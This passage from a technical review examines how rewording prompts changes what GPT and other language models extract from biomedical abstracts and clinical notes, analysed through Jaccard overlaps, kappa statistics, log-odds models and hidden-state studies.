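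Prompt 7 had a large advantage because its list contained exactly the codes in the gold standard for that corpus. Without the list, both models did worse than older software. PhenoTagger, which combines dictionary lookup with a small language model trained on biomedical text, reached an F1 of 0.72 on the abstracts and 0.61 on the examinations when every mention counted separately. On that stricter count, GPT-4's best scores without the list were 0.27 and 0.44, both with Prompt 4.

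At least one row of the published results seems to be wrong. Prompts 5 and 6 have identical precision and recall on the examinations, yet GPT-4 returned 1,287 codes with Prompt 5 and 432 with Prompt 6. Equal precision and recall would require lists of about the same length.

### Overlap between prompts

With GPT-3.5 on the abstracts, Prompt 2 found 51 percent of the correct codes that Prompt 1 found. Those shared codes made up 93 percent of Prompt 2's own correct codes. So for every 100 correct codes from Prompt 1, Prompt 2 found about 55, including 51 that Prompt 1 also found. The Jaccard index is 51/(100 + 55 − 51), or 0.49.

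Prompts 1 and 2 differed mainly in how many codes they returned, so their overlap of 51 percent could not have been much higher. Even if Prompt 1 had found all of Prompt 2's correct codes, the overlap and the Jaccard index would both have been only 0.55. Switching from Prompt 1 to Prompt 2 would lose 49 correct codes and gain four.

The overlap was also far higher than chance would produce. Prompt 2 found 12 percent of all the codes in the gold standard but 51 percent of the codes that Prompt 1 correctly found. If the two prompts' correct codes had been unrelated, the second figure would also have been about 12 percent. This is probably because some codes are easy to find with almost any prompt, for instance because the text uses the ontology's own term.

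The two prompts agreed less on errors. For every 100 incorrect codes from Prompt 1, Prompt 2 returned about 46, of which 27 were the same, giving a Jaccard index of 0.23. The index was low partly because Prompt 2 returned fewer incorrect codes, which limited it to at most 0.46. But Prompt 2 also made 19 errors that Prompt 1 did not. Chance would explain few of the 27 shared errors, since more than 16,500 codes were available and two prompts would rarely give the same document the same wrong one by accident.

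The appendix to the preprint by Groza and colleagues gives directional overlaps for every pair. Converted to Jaccard indices, the figures for Prompt 1 against the other six on the abstracts are:

| Prompt 1 compared with | GPT-3.5, correct | GPT-3.5, incorrect | GPT-4, correct | GPT-4, incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 2 | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Prompt 3 | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.66 | 0.20 |
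| Prompt 4 | 0.38 | 0.04 | 0.65 | 0.19 |
| Prompt 5 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| Prompt 6 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Prompt 7 | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.47 | 0.04 |

For both models, the prompts agreed less on errors than on correct codes in every row. Switching between Prompts 1 and 2 changed GPT-4's output much less than GPT-3.5's. GPT-4 returned lists of almost equal length for the two prompts, and more than 90 percent of the correct codes from each prompt also appeared in the other's list.

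Some of the lowest figures reflect large differences in how many codes the prompts produced. GPT-3.5 returned 978 codes with Prompt 1 and 7,780 with Prompt 3. About a fifth of Prompt 1's errors reappeared with Prompt 3, but they made up only 3 percent of Prompt 3's much longer list of errors.

Only the first row comes close to a test of wording, though Prompt 2 also adds the instruction about blank codes. The lower rows reflect changes in method as well as wording, because Prompt 3 also asks for positions, Prompts 5 and 6 split the work into two calls, and Prompt 7 supplies the codes.

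Changing the model can change the output more than changing the prompt. When GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both received Prompt 1, the Jaccard index between their outputs was 0.44 for correct codes and 0.03 for errors. GPT-4's outputs under Prompts 1 and 2 overlapped far more, with indices of 0.85 and 0.47. But switching GPT-3.5 from Prompt 1 to Prompt 3 changed the errors about as much as replacing it with GPT-4 did.

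The examination entries show the same pattern for Prompts 1 and 2. With GPT-3.5, the indices were 0.41 for correct codes and 0.13 for errors. With GPT-4, they were 0.90 and 0.49. The GPT-3.5 figure for errors is based on very few cases, because Prompt 2 returned only 53 codes, of which about 17 were wrong.

The published overlaps for GPT-4 with Prompt 7 on the examinations are best ignored. They imply that GPT-4 found about 23 percent of the gold codes, but the reported recall is 73 percent. The lower figure matches a separate experiment in which the researchers gave the model a list made for the other corpus, so the overlap table may contain that experiment's results by mistake.

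### Five runs of one prompt

Groza and colleagues also ran Prompt 1 five times on GPT-4. Precision and recall stayed within 0.01, but the codes varied from run to run. All five runs shared 75.82 percent of the correct codes, 28.09 percent of the incorrect codes and 86.6 percent of the missed ones.

These percentages are not directly comparable with the overlap between two prompts, because five runs are less likely to agree than two. If a model includes a code in 90 percent of runs, it will include that code in both of two runs 81 percent of the time (0.9²), but in all of five runs only 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵).

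The paper also does not name the corpus or state what the percentages are shares of. They could be shares of all the distinct codes that appeared in any of the five runs, or of the codes in a single run. The percentages for correct and missed codes offer only a partial check. If they are shares of all distinct codes, then 39 percent of the gold codes turned up in at least one run and 30 percent in all five, so recall in a single run must lie between 0.30 and 0.39. Prompt 1's recall was 0.34 on the abstracts and 0.44 on the examinations, so this reading fits only the abstracts. Shares of a single run's codes would fit either corpus.

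Suppose the percentages do refer to all distinct codes. Of every 100 incorrect codes, 28 appeared in all five runs, and the other 72 appeared in between one and four. Agreement between two runs depends on how often those 72 appeared:

- If each appeared in two runs, an average pair of runs would share about 35 of 78 distinct codes, a Jaccard index of 0.45. This is the lowest possible value.
- If each appeared in four runs, an average pair would share about 71 of 100, an index of 0.71. This is the highest.

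The same calculation for correct codes gives a range of 0.84 to 0.90. The indices for Prompts 1 and 2 on GPT-4 were 0.85 for correct codes and 0.47 for errors, so each falls inside its range for repeated runs of Prompt 1 alone. If the percentages are instead shares of a single run's list, the ranges are wider (0.61 to 0.89 for correct codes and 0.16 to 0.70 for errors), and both indices still fall inside them.

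The study therefore provides no good evidence that changing "phenotypes and clinical abnormalities" to "phenotypes" altered GPT-4's output more than rerunning the same prompt would have. It doesn't rule out an effect either, since on the first reading, rewording could have lowered agreement on errors by as much as 0.24. Prompts 5, 6 and 7 each had agreement with Prompt 1 below both sets of ranges, so splitting the task in two or supplying the codes probably changed the output more than a repeat would.

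The study ran one prompt five times with GPT-4. It has no repeated runs for GPT-4's other six prompts or for GPT-3.5, where the difference between Prompts 1 and 2 was largest. Running each prompt twice would have answered the question much better.

### Errors that recurred

Most errors changed from run to run, but a few were very persistent. Groza and colleagues list the five most frequent wrong codes for each prompt and model. "Poor wound healing" and "Cerebral hamartoma" (a benign malformation in the brain) are on GPT-4's lists for all seven prompts. "Intellectual disability, profound" is on GPT-3.5's lists for six of the seven.

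Many of these errors came from names of diseases. The ontology describes the features of diseases and often has no code for the disease itself, so the right response to "Angelman's syndrome" was to return no code. GPT-3.5 coded it as "Decreased body weight" and GPT-4 as "Poor wound healing". For "Neurofibromatosis type 2", GPT-3.5 gave "Intellectual disability, profound" and GPT-4 gave "Cerebral hamartoma". Both models made the same kind of mistake on the same words, but their answers count as unrelated errors when only the codes are compared.

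Groza and colleagues describe the frequent errors as fairly consistent within a model and completely different between models. "Completely" is slightly too strong, because "Intellectual disability, severe" appears on the top-five error lists for both models. The lists also favour consistent errors, since an error has to happen often to reach the top five. They are compatible with the finding that all five runs shared only 28 percent of incorrect codes, because a few frequent errors can recur across runs while many rare ones appear in only some.

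Some of the "incorrect" codes were probably right. In *FastHPOCR*, Groza, Gration and colleagues (2024) tested a dictionary-based program on the same two corpora. About 11 percent of its apparent errors on the abstracts were valid codes that the annotators had left out, and the researchers later added 137 annotations. In the examinations, the program lost marks for coding "hernia" inside "umbilical hernia", because the gold standard has only the more specific term. The 11 percent figure may not hold for GPT models. But if prompts agree more often on valid codes than on wrong ones, valid codes missing from the gold standard would make the prompts' errors look more alike than they are.

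### Later systems that look codes up

In Prompts 1 to 6, the models had to produce the codes from memory, so two prompts could pick out the same phrase and still disagree because the model gave it a different code each time. The low agreement on errors may partly reflect poor memory for codes rather than different readings of the text. Groza and colleagues also tried Llama 2, an open model from Meta, which scored between 0 and 0.01 and mixed in codes from other medical vocabularies.

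Having to recall codes from memory can greatly affect a model's accuracy. In *Improving Automated Deep Phenotyping Through Large Language Models Using Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Garcia, Westerfield and colleagues (2024) tested Llama-3 70B on 77 published case reports. The model reached an F1 of 0.12 alone and 0.80 as part of RAG-HPO, a system in which it first extracts phrases that describe the patient's health. A program then compares each phrase with a database of more than 54,000 phrases with known codes. If the phrase matches an entry exactly, the program assigns that entry's code. Otherwise, the program retrieves the 20 entries closest in meaning, and the model chooses among them after seeing the original sentence.

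Most of the remaining errors were near misses. Of 256 wrong codes, 163 were related to the right one in the ontology, 86 were unrelated and only seven did not exist. For example, the system coded "healed tongue lacerations" as glossitis, an inflammation of the tongue. Some unrelated codes arose because the model had to choose from the retrieved list even when no term on it fitted. *An artificial intelligence framework for end-to-end rare disease phenotyping from clinical notes* (Shyr, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that avoids this problem by retrieving ten terms and letting the model answer "none".

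The model is still useful after retrieval, because the term with the highest similarity score may be wrong. In an example from *A simplified retriever to improve accuracy of phenotype normalizations*, the highest-scoring term for "absent ankle jerks" was "Absent knee jerk reflex". GPT-3.5 correctly chose "Absent ankle reflexes", which had a slightly lower score.

Other recent systems also separate finding a phrase from assigning its code. In *Extraction of Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO) Concepts from Clinical Notes*, Larsen, Campbell and colleagues (2026) use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to outside tools. In *A systematic assessment of large language models' knowledge of rare diseases*, Groza, Marcello and colleagues (2025) had models describe the features of diseases in plain words, then used FastHPOCR to assign codes. Three small models all had to agree that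 each code matched its description. In a manual check covering 500 diseases, 2.5 percent of the codes were wrong.

*Overview of CHIP 2026 Shared Task 1* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to extract phenotypes from full research articles. The winning team used several programs to propose phrases, retrieved possible codes for each phrase, and trained a ranking model to choose among them. Its F1 was 0.83 for the codes in an article, but only 0.71 for assigning codes to the right patient. A lookup cannot determine whether a symptom belongs to the patient or to a relative mentioned in the same article.

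Retrieval should remove one cause of disagreement between prompts. But the prompt still affects which phrases the model extracts, and a slightly different phrase may retrieve different candidates. Garcia, Shyr, Zhu and their colleagues evaluated accuracy, not agreement between prompts, so their results do not show how much disagreement remains.

Agreement can be much higher when models check for named phenotypes instead of listing any they find. *Documenting Trofinetide Treatment Phenotypes in Rett Syndrome with a Dual-LLM Consensus Pipeline* (2026) used two models to look for 17 phenotypes in clinical notes about Rett syndrome, a rare neurological disorder. The models had independently written prompts, yet they agreed on 96.6 percent of answers, with a kappa of 0.93. Repeated runs changed the text of the answers more often than the yes/no verdict, which suggests that fixed answer choices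 hide some of the variation.

Rewording a prompt about diarrhoea still changed how often two models agreed. The researchers ran both versions of the prompt on the same 2,260 notes, and agreement between the models rose from 95.1 percent (a kappa of 0.805) with the first version to 98.0 percent (0.878) with the revised one. The number of notes on which they disagreed therefore fell from about 111 to 45. This comparison does not show how many answers changed between the wordings, or whether the answers became more accurate, since two models can agree on the same mistake. The researchers compared some answers with experts' judgements, but with only six cases per phenotype they could not tell whether agreement between the models was a reliable sign of accuracy.

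## How a change of words changes the list of items

Rewording a prompt can change an extracted list in at least four ways. It can change what counts as an item, how readily the model includes doubtful candidates, the order in which the model writes the items, or the layout of the answer. One edit may change several of these at once, so it is often hard to tell which one caused a particular difference in the list.

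### The scope of a category

A narrower noun in a prompt should give a shorter list, because the model has fewer kinds of things to look for. In the preprint by Groza and colleagues, GPT-3.5 returned 978 codes from the research abstracts when asked for "phenotypes and clinical abnormalities" and 460 when asked only for "phenotypes". Recall fell from 0.21 to 0.12, while precision rose from 0.45 to 0.51. GPT-4's count hardly changed (1,617 and 1,605). The prompt with the narrower noun also allowed blank codes, so the noun may not explain all of GPT-3.5's drop.

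The two prompts that split the work into separate calls give a cleaner comparison, because their instructions are almost identical apart from the noun. With the narrower noun, GPT-4 returned 977 codes instead of 1,408, and GPT-3.5 returned 771 instead of 1,095. Both counts fell by about 30 percent, so the noun did affect GPT-4. Run-to-run variation probably doesn't explain GPT-4's drop, because its precision and recall moved by only 0.01 when the researchers ran another prompt five times.

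The choice of noun matters for GPT-4 in the split prompts but not in the single-call prompts, probably because the single-call prompts tell the model to match its findings to the Human Phenotype Ontology, which defines the category whatever noun the prompt uses. In the split version, the call that finds the phrases does not mention the ontology, so only the noun indicates what to extract. If this is right, the choice of noun should matter less in a prompt that defines its category.

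A noun can also suit one type of document better than another. Schmidt, Hair and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Use of a Large Language Model for Data Extraction*, used GPT-4 to extract study details from research abstracts. For animal experiments, asking for "specific biological parameters" worked better than asking for "outcomes", although the researchers note that the new phrase might be too narrow.

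### Borderline items

Some words change how many items a model lists without changing what counts as an item. For example, GPT-4 reported more outcomes when Schmidt and colleagues asked for a "complete list" of them.

In a simple model of this effect, each candidate item has log-odds ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the language model would include it. The log-odds are above zero when inclusion is more likely than omission, and the language model is assumed to include every candidate above zero. If new wording lowers the log-odds by 0.5, a candidate at +0.3 (a probability of 0.57) drops to −0.2 (0.45) and disappears from the list, while a candidate at +4 (0.98) drops to +3.5 (0.97) and stays. A small change of wording can therefore add or remove borderline items, which have log-odds near zero.

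What happens to the whole list depends on whether every candidate shifts by the same amount. The log-odds in this table are invented:

| Candidate | Original prompt | Same shift for all | Different shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypertension | +4.0 | +3.5 | +3.8 |
| Migraine | +1.2 | +0.7 | +1.5 |
| Chest pain | +0.3 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Father's stroke | −0.2 | −0.7 | +0.3 |
| **Items returned** | Hypertension, migraine, chest pain | Hypertension, migraine | Hypertension, migraine, father's stroke |

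A uniform shift keeps the candidates in the same order, so it can only lengthen or shorten the list, and every item on the shorter list is also on the longer one. A change of wording can replace chest pain with the father's stroke only if it affects the two candidates differently. A replacement is harder to notice than a change in length because the number of items stays the same.

In the phenotype study, GPT-3.5's correct codes fit a uniform shift fairly well, since nearly all of those returned for "phenotypes" were also in the longer list for "phenotypes and clinical abnormalities". The errors in the two lists overlapped less, which suggests that some candidates shifted differently from others. But some of the new errors may have come from run-to-run variation, which nobody measured for that model.

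Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, offers broader evidence from classification and multiple-choice tasks. Sadrieh compares the gap in score between the best and worst prompt templates for each question, averaged over all questions, with the gap between the templates with the best and worst average scores. The two gaps would be equal if the same template were best for every question and another were always worst. Across four fine-tuned models with up to 8 billion parameters, a fixed ranking of templates left 54 percent of the question-level gap unexplained. The unexplained share was above 70 percent on two of the tasks and only 15 percent on HellaSwag, where models choose the most plausible ending for a passage.

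Sadrieh's measure may overstate how much the shifts differ between items. If a template makes "yes" more likely for every question, scores go up where the right answer is "yes" and down where it is "no". The measure would treat this as a question-specific effect, even though the log-odds of "yes" shifted by the same amount on every question.

Such shifts can also be systematic. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), models selected genes from the same experimental results under two similar prompts. The selections differed between the prompts even where repeated runs of each prompt selected nearly the same genes, so randomness between runs cannot be the main cause. However, the prompts differed slightly in emphasis, which the paper acknowledges may have changed the selection criteria.

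### Items already written

Each item in the list depends partly on the ones before it, although the log-odds model treats each candidate as a separate decision. If the list begins with "nausea and vomiting", a separate entry for "vomiting" probably becomes less likely. If the first five entries are all diagnoses, the language model may be less likely to list a symptom next. New wording that directly affects only the first item can therefore change several later ones.

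The model also has to choose when to end the list. In JSON, a common format for structured data, it writes a comma after an item to continue or a closing bracket to stop. Suppose that after the fifth item the comma has a probability of 0.52 and the bracket 0.48. The log-odds of continuing are then only +0.08, so a shift of −0.1 ends the list. The model then omits every later item, even a candidate at +4 that it would almost certainly have written if the list had continued.

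A model can miss many entities when a limit on output length stops it early. Han, Yagahara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition*, trained nine open models to extract entities of 113 types from published case reports. With a limit of 900 tokens, each model was cut off on 79 to 87 of the 433 test sentences, which contained about half of all the entities. For the eight larger models, recall was 0.57 to 0.59 on those sentences and 0.91 to 0.94 on the rest. Raising the limit to 2,600 or 4,096 tokens increased average F1 by 0.05 to 0.09, as recall rose and precision changed relatively little.

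The limit caused these stops, not the prompt, but wording affects how soon a list reaches the limit. If each item takes 15 tokens, 900 tokens hold 60 items, but they hold only 20 if the prompt also requests a supporting quote and each item takes 45 tokens. A software setting would cause the missing items, but an evaluator who compared the two prompts might blame the request for quotes. Han and colleagues did not compare wordings, so their figures do not show how often an ordinary paraphrase makes a model stop early.

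### Field names, question order and output format

Schmidt and colleagues sent all their questions about an abstract in one request, as a list of fields. Each field had a name, a type and an instruction, such as "subjects_number: number // how many subjects were used in this study?" The model answered by writing each name followed by a value. The field name therefore labels the value in the database and also comes immediately before the answer in the text the model is continuing. The researchers found that "n_participants" worked much better than "study_size", and GPT-4 extracted outcomes better after they renamed the field from "outcomes" to "outcome_measures".

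The order of the questions mattered too. One question about the participants got a good answer near the top of the list, but often got none further down or when sent alone. For animal studies, moving the question about the comparison groups to the top produced much more detail, such as the dose of a drug. This may be partly because earlier answers serve as context for later ones. But the participants question often failed even when sent alone, so the neighbouring questions may have helped by indicating what kind of study the abstract described.

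These observations are early and informal. The researchers developed the prompts in December 2023 on two abstracts per research area. They tried about 20 versions of the outcomes question for animal studies and did not count how often each change helped. When they ran the final prompts twice on 30 other abstracts, 7 percent of the free-text answers changed in substance and another 23 percent changed slightly. Some of the improvements they noticed during development could have been this kind of variation.

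Layout can also add text between the question and the answer. In Murin's evidence-first prompt, the model quotes the clinical note before it fills in a field, so the value may depend on which passage it quoted.

Enforcing a format often has little effect on accuracy. Han and colleagues ran the same prompt on models without task-specific training, with and without software that forces the output to follow a schema. In seven of the nine models, F1 changed by −0.014 to +0.008, though the extracted items may still have changed. The two exceptions were models that write out their reasoning before they answer. F1 for one of them fell from 0.150 to zero, probably because the schema applied to the reasoning as well as to the answer. When the researchers allowed it some extra tokens, let it reason freely and enforced the schema only on the answer, its F1 was 0.172.

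### How paraphrases differ inside the model

A language model converts text into vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and transforms them in a series of layers. The vector at a given layer is called a hidden state, and the model uses the final one to calculate probabilities for the next token. Two paraphrases of a prompt produce different hidden states, h₀ and h₁. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, estimate how much this difference changes the log-probability of a token y:

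log p(y | h₁) − log p(y | h₀) ≈ g · (h₁ − h₀)

The gradient g describes how quickly the log-probability changes as each number in h₀ changes. The formula is a first-order Taylor expansion, which means that it treats the model's behaviour near h₀ as a straight slope. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the product of two vectors cannot exceed the product of their lengths, which gives an approximate upper bound:

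|log p(y | h₁) − log p(y | h₀)| ≤ ‖g‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖

Rewording a prompt can change a token's log-probability by at most the length of the gradient times the distance between the two paraphrases' hidden states. If the gradient has a length of 0.02 and the hidden states are 70 apart, the bound is 1.4, so rewording could multiply or divide the token's probability by at most about four. For a yes/no field, the log-odds of "yes" are log p(yes) − log p(no). If the same bound applies to both terms, rewording could shift the log-odds by up to 2.8. That is enough to flip an item from "yes" to "no" if its log-odds are +0.3, but not if they are +4.

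Liu and Chu found that in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, the distance between paraphrases grew from almost zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank, but not enough to stop the bound from rising. An image classifier, by contrast, brought pictures of the same class closer together through most of its layers. In most of Liu and Chu's tests, typing errors in a prompt moved the hidden states further than stray spaces or punctuation did, and synonyms moved them least.

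The contrast with the image classifier is less clear than it looks. Liu and Chu scaled the classifier's vectors to a length of one but evidently not the language model's, because some of the language model's distances exceed 2, the maximum between two vectors of length one. Hidden states usually get longer in later layers, which would increase the distance between two paraphrases even if the angle between them stayed the same.

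Liu and Chu also ran a model on one wording, replaced its hidden state at a chosen layer with the hidden state from the other wording, and let the remaining layers continue. Without the replacement, the log-probability of the correct answer in a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters differed between wordings by 2.49 on average, a factor of about 12 in probability. The difference fell to 1.66 when they made the replacement a quarter of the way through the layers, 1.06 halfway through and 0.73 at three quarters. It also fell in all 11 models on all four multiple-choice datasets.

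This test is good evidence that the effect of wording passes through the hidden states. It is weaker evidence that distance matters, because giving the later layers the same input should make their outputs more alike whatever caused the original difference.

The bound is only an upper limit on how much the log-probability can change. If the difference between two hidden states is at right angles to the gradient, the log-probability barely changes, however far apart they are. The straight-line approximation is reliable only for small differences, and 70 may not be small. The models had at most 4 billion parameters. The analysis covers a single token, usually the letter of a multiple-choice answer, whereas an extractor may write hundreds of tokens.

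Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, looked for changes that the final answer does not reveal. They tested 50 open models, mostly on multiple-choice questions, with templates that differed only in details such as capital letters and separators. For each question, they hid different combinations of words and recorded the log-odds of the correct answer, v. The interaction between two words is the part of v that appears only when both are visible:

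I = v(both) − v(first only) − v(second only) + v(neither)

In the sentence "He is a green hand", the words "green" and "hand" together mean a beginner, which neither means alone. If v is 1.5 with both words, 0.1 with only "green", 0.2 with only "hand" and 0 with neither, the interaction is 1.2. Larger groups of words also have interactions, calculated the same way.

Qin and colleagues score a model by dividing each strong interaction's change between two templates by its average size under both. The result is 0 if nothing changes and 2 if the interaction changes sign. The averages ranged from 1.27 for the most stable model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to 1.75 for the least stable, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. Even when two templates led to the same answer, most strong interactions had changed sign, more than doubled or shrunk by more than half. Scores were lower for larger models, models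 trained to follow instructions, and models that use all their parameters on every token. Adding worked examples to the prompt also lowered scores, and for most models the first example had the largest effect.

A model can therefore give the same answer twice while the calculation behind it changes a lot. In extraction, an item that stays on the list after one rewording could be closer to dropping off than it seems. But the scores may exaggerate the instability. An interaction among ten words combines 1,024 values of v with alternating signs, so small changes in those values can add up to a large one, which fits the finding that interactions among many words were the least stable. Changes in different interactions can also cancel out, so they don't affect the answer.

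### How much of the effect comes from scoring

Some reported sensitivity to prompts comes from the way researchers score the answers. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates each. A common way to score multiple-choice questions is to compare the probabilities the model assigns to the answer letters, without looking at what it writes. Scored this way, Gemma-2's accuracy on a set of science questions ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When another language model judged the written answers, the standard deviation was 0.005. On mathematics problems, where the scoring program recognised equivalent expressions, sensitivity was low with either method.

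The objection weakens Liu and Chu's results in particular. Some of their 12 templates tell the model to reply with a letter and others do not. A letter may become less likely as the next token only because the model starts with a full sentence, even if it then gives the same answer.

The objection also applies to extraction when a program compares exact text, as with "distention" and "mild distention".

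Individual answers can change even when accuracy is stable. Hua and colleagues had people mark the answers to 300 questions under all 12 templates. Only 73 percent of the questions were always right or always wrong, and on a set of very difficult science questions the figure was 52 percent. The answers themselves may have varied more, because two different wrong answers count as agreement.

Hua and colleagues did not test extraction, where some changes do not depend on how the output is scored. The number of codes GPT-3.5 returned fell from 978 to 460, and those counts would be the same under any matching rule or gold standard. A more lenient rule can match two wordings of the same finding, but that does not restore an item that one of the prompts left out.

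## Which items and fields prompts disagree about

Two prompts for the same schema can agree almost perfectly on one field and poorly on another. Agreement tends to be lower when the text does not give a clear answer, so the model has to decide how to treat missing information or choose among vague categories. The most detailed evidence comes from Murin, who ran three prompts on two sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to extract fields from hospital discharge summaries.

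### Absence and silence

The 17 flags in Murin's schema record facts such as acute kidney injury, living alone or active substance use. The value should be "yes" if the note states the fact, "no" if the note denies it ("patient denies alcohol use") and "not documented" if the note doesn't mention it. Prompt A describes the task in prose, B has the model find evidence before it answers, and C is a questionnaire. There was no gold standard, so the results measure only agreement.

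The median kappa between prompts, measured on 1,500 notes at temperature zero, was 0.69 for the small model (GPT-5.4-nano) and 0.68 for the large one. The two models differed much more on individual fields. The large model's kappa was 0.42 higher than the small model's for cognitive impairment and 0.40 lower for acute kidney injury.

For the small model, Murin also sorted the disagreements on 6,500 notes by the values involved:

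| Values the two prompts gave | Share of disagreements |
|---|---|
| "No" and "not documented" | 68.6% |
| "Yes" and "not documented" | 29.4% |
| "Yes" and "no" | 1.9% |

Different prompts rarely produced directly contradictory results. The first row matters to a researcher who wants to count patients who deny drinking, but not to one who only needs to find patients with kidney injury.

When Murin merged "no" and "not documented" into one value, median kappa rose to 0.81 for the small model and 0.91 for the large one. The large model's median rose more, which seems to contradict the paper's claim that this model rarely confuses the two values. For acute kidney injury, the large model's kappa was 0.40 below the small model's before the merger and 0.06 above it afterward.

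Some of this disagreement probably comes from differences in the prompts' rules. If a note mentions a "palliative approach" but no consultation with the palliative care team, prompt B requires "no" for the consultation field. Under prompts A and C, such a mention does not count as a consultation, but the answer could be either "no" or "not documented". For a patient with acute delirium but no chronic impairment, A and C require "no" for cognitive impairment, while B allows either value. Prompt C also includes an instruction to use "no" sparingly, probably because of an automatic revision that only this prompt went through. A careful human annotator might therefore fill in these fields differently under each prompt. Nobody has measured how much of the 68.6 percent comes from such differences.

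Knap, Kvapilíková and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Criminal Court Decisions*, extracted facts from 200 Slovak judgments on drink-driving. One field was the status of the driver's licence. If a judgment mentions no ban or missing licence, the reader must decide whether to assume the licence was valid. Two law students chose the same value for this field in 18 percent of cases with the first version of the instructions (kappa −0.03) and in 74 percent with a revised version (kappa 0.57), although they had also had more practice by then.

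A schema can settle how to record a finding that the text doesn't mention by counting it as absent. *Combining Clinician Expertise with Prompt Engineering enhances Small Language Models Reliability* (Corso, Peppoloni and colleagues, 2025) did this for bone, brain and liver metastases in Italian lung cancer records, and a Llama model with 8 billion parameters was more than 90 percent accurate on all three. The drawback is that a metastasis the model overlooked looks the same in the database as one the doctors ruled out.

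### What merging values does to agreement

Merging two values can never lower the percentage of agreement, because any pair of answers that matched before still matches. Kappa can go either way, because merging also raises the agreement expected by chance. These invented results for two fields, each filled in by two prompts on 100 notes, show both outcomes:

| | Field 1 | Field 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both "yes" | 20 | 10 |
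| Both "no" | 10 | 30 |
| Both "not documented" | 50 | 50 |
| One "no", one "not documented" | 12 | 0 |
| One "yes", one "not documented" | 8 | 10 |
| Agreement before and after merging | 80%, 92% | 90%, 90% |
| Kappa before and after merging | 0.64, 0.78 | 0.83, 0.61 |

Each kind of disagreement is split evenly between the two prompts. In Field 1, merging removes 12 of the 20 disagreements. In Field 2, it removes none of the ten and discards a distinction the prompts had drawn consistently. Chance agreement in Field 2 rises from 0.42 to 0.75, so the same ten disagreements lower chance-corrected agreement more.

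Merging "no" with "not documented" raised the median kappa, but Murin saw kappa fall in a few fields, including delayed discharge and lack of social support. Because merging does not always raise kappa, the higher median is evidence that the prompts disagreed mostly about these two values. The merger also cut the number of disagreements from 24,523 to 7,688, or by about 69 percent. Murin gives this figure more weight because it does not depend on how common each value is. Some drop was certain, since merging two values removes every disagreement between them, but combining "yes" with "not documented" would have removed only 29.4 percent.

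Murin relabelled existing answers and did not run a yes/no version of the prompts. A model given only two options might answer differently, so the merged kappas only estimate what a simpler schema would achieve.

### Vague and catch-all categories

The models also had to choose each note's main reason for admission from 47 tags. Any two of Murin's prompts gave different tags on 11 to 12 percent of notes with the large model and 26 to 32 percent with the small model.

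Much of this disagreement involved catch-all tags such as "other" and "other cardiac". A note about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, usually names the condition, so its tag has a large lead over the alternatives. A catch-all applies only when no specific tag fits, so no phrase in the note points to it, and it competes with all the specific tags. For a patient with mild valve disease, "valve disease" and "other cardiac" may be almost tied, and a small change in the prompt's wording can decide between them. This pair was among those most often swapped between prompts, as was "obstetric" and "other".

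The tags that the small model used most often also tended to cause the most disagreement between prompts (rank correlation 0.92). This is partly because a tag on a quarter of all notes has more chances to cause disagreement than one on 1 percent. But catch-all tags also caused more disagreement per use than sharply defined tags such as pulmonary embolism.

The small model used different catch-alls under different prompts. This table shows the share of notes that received each tag, whether or not it was the main reason:

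| Tag | Prompt A | Prompt B | Prompt C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other | 26.2% | 27.8% | 16.6% |
| Other symptom without a firm diagnosis | 9.3% | 5.1% | 15.5% |
| Other infection | 11.8% | 7.6% | 7.4% |
| Average number of tags per note | 1.83 | 1.62 | 1.49 |

Murin calls Prompt C the most specific of the three because it led to the fewest uses of "other", but it also led to the most uses of the vague symptom tag. The three catch-all tags together made up 25 to 27 percent of all tags under each prompt, so the wording mostly affected which of them the model used.

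Prompts that encourage tagging more strongly produce more tags per note. Prompt A asks for completeness and adds that "over-tagging is a minor error". Prompt B asks for completeness without that reassurance, and Prompt C just asks for every tag that applies. Such phrases would likely lead the model to tag borderline items, but the prompts differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect.

Catch-all tags made up 26 percent of the large model's tags, compared with 44 percent of the small model's. The large model used the plain "other" tag 3.1 percent of the time, compared with 13.8 percent for the small model, and used tags such as "planned procedure" and "fracture" more often.

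Clear definitions also seem to improve agreement in fields with fewer options. Murin's prompts agreed on 95 to 97 percent of notes about the patient's mental status and ability to function, but on only 70 to 84 percent about the patient's condition at discharge. All three prompts give sample phrases for the mental status options, such as "alert and oriented" for an intact patient, but none defines how a "stable" condition differs from an "unchanged" one. The prompts nearly always agreed when the patient had died, which requires no interpretation. These percentages aren't corrected for chance agreement, so they may partly reflect how common each value is.

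### Changing the prompt and changing the model

When Murin kept the prompt and switched between the small and the large model, the extracted main reason for admission changed on 46 to 48 percent of notes. Rewording the prompt changed about a quarter as many on the large model, but more than half as many on the small one. On the 17 flags, median kappa was 0.32 to 0.43 between models with the same prompt, compared with almost 0.7 between prompts on the same model. Merging "no" and "not documented" raised the agreement between models to about 0.7, so the models also differed largely in which of the two they chose when a note didn't mention something.

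The two models were a flagship and a much smaller version of it, so the gap may be wider than a routine upgrade would produce. Çelebi and Penczynski (2026), in *Much Ado about Prompting*, compared three OpenAI flagships, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, on chat messages from economics experiments. Agreement between neighbouring generations was 0.84 to 0.91 on Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa. These tasks had two to four labels rather than 47, which also makes agreement easier.

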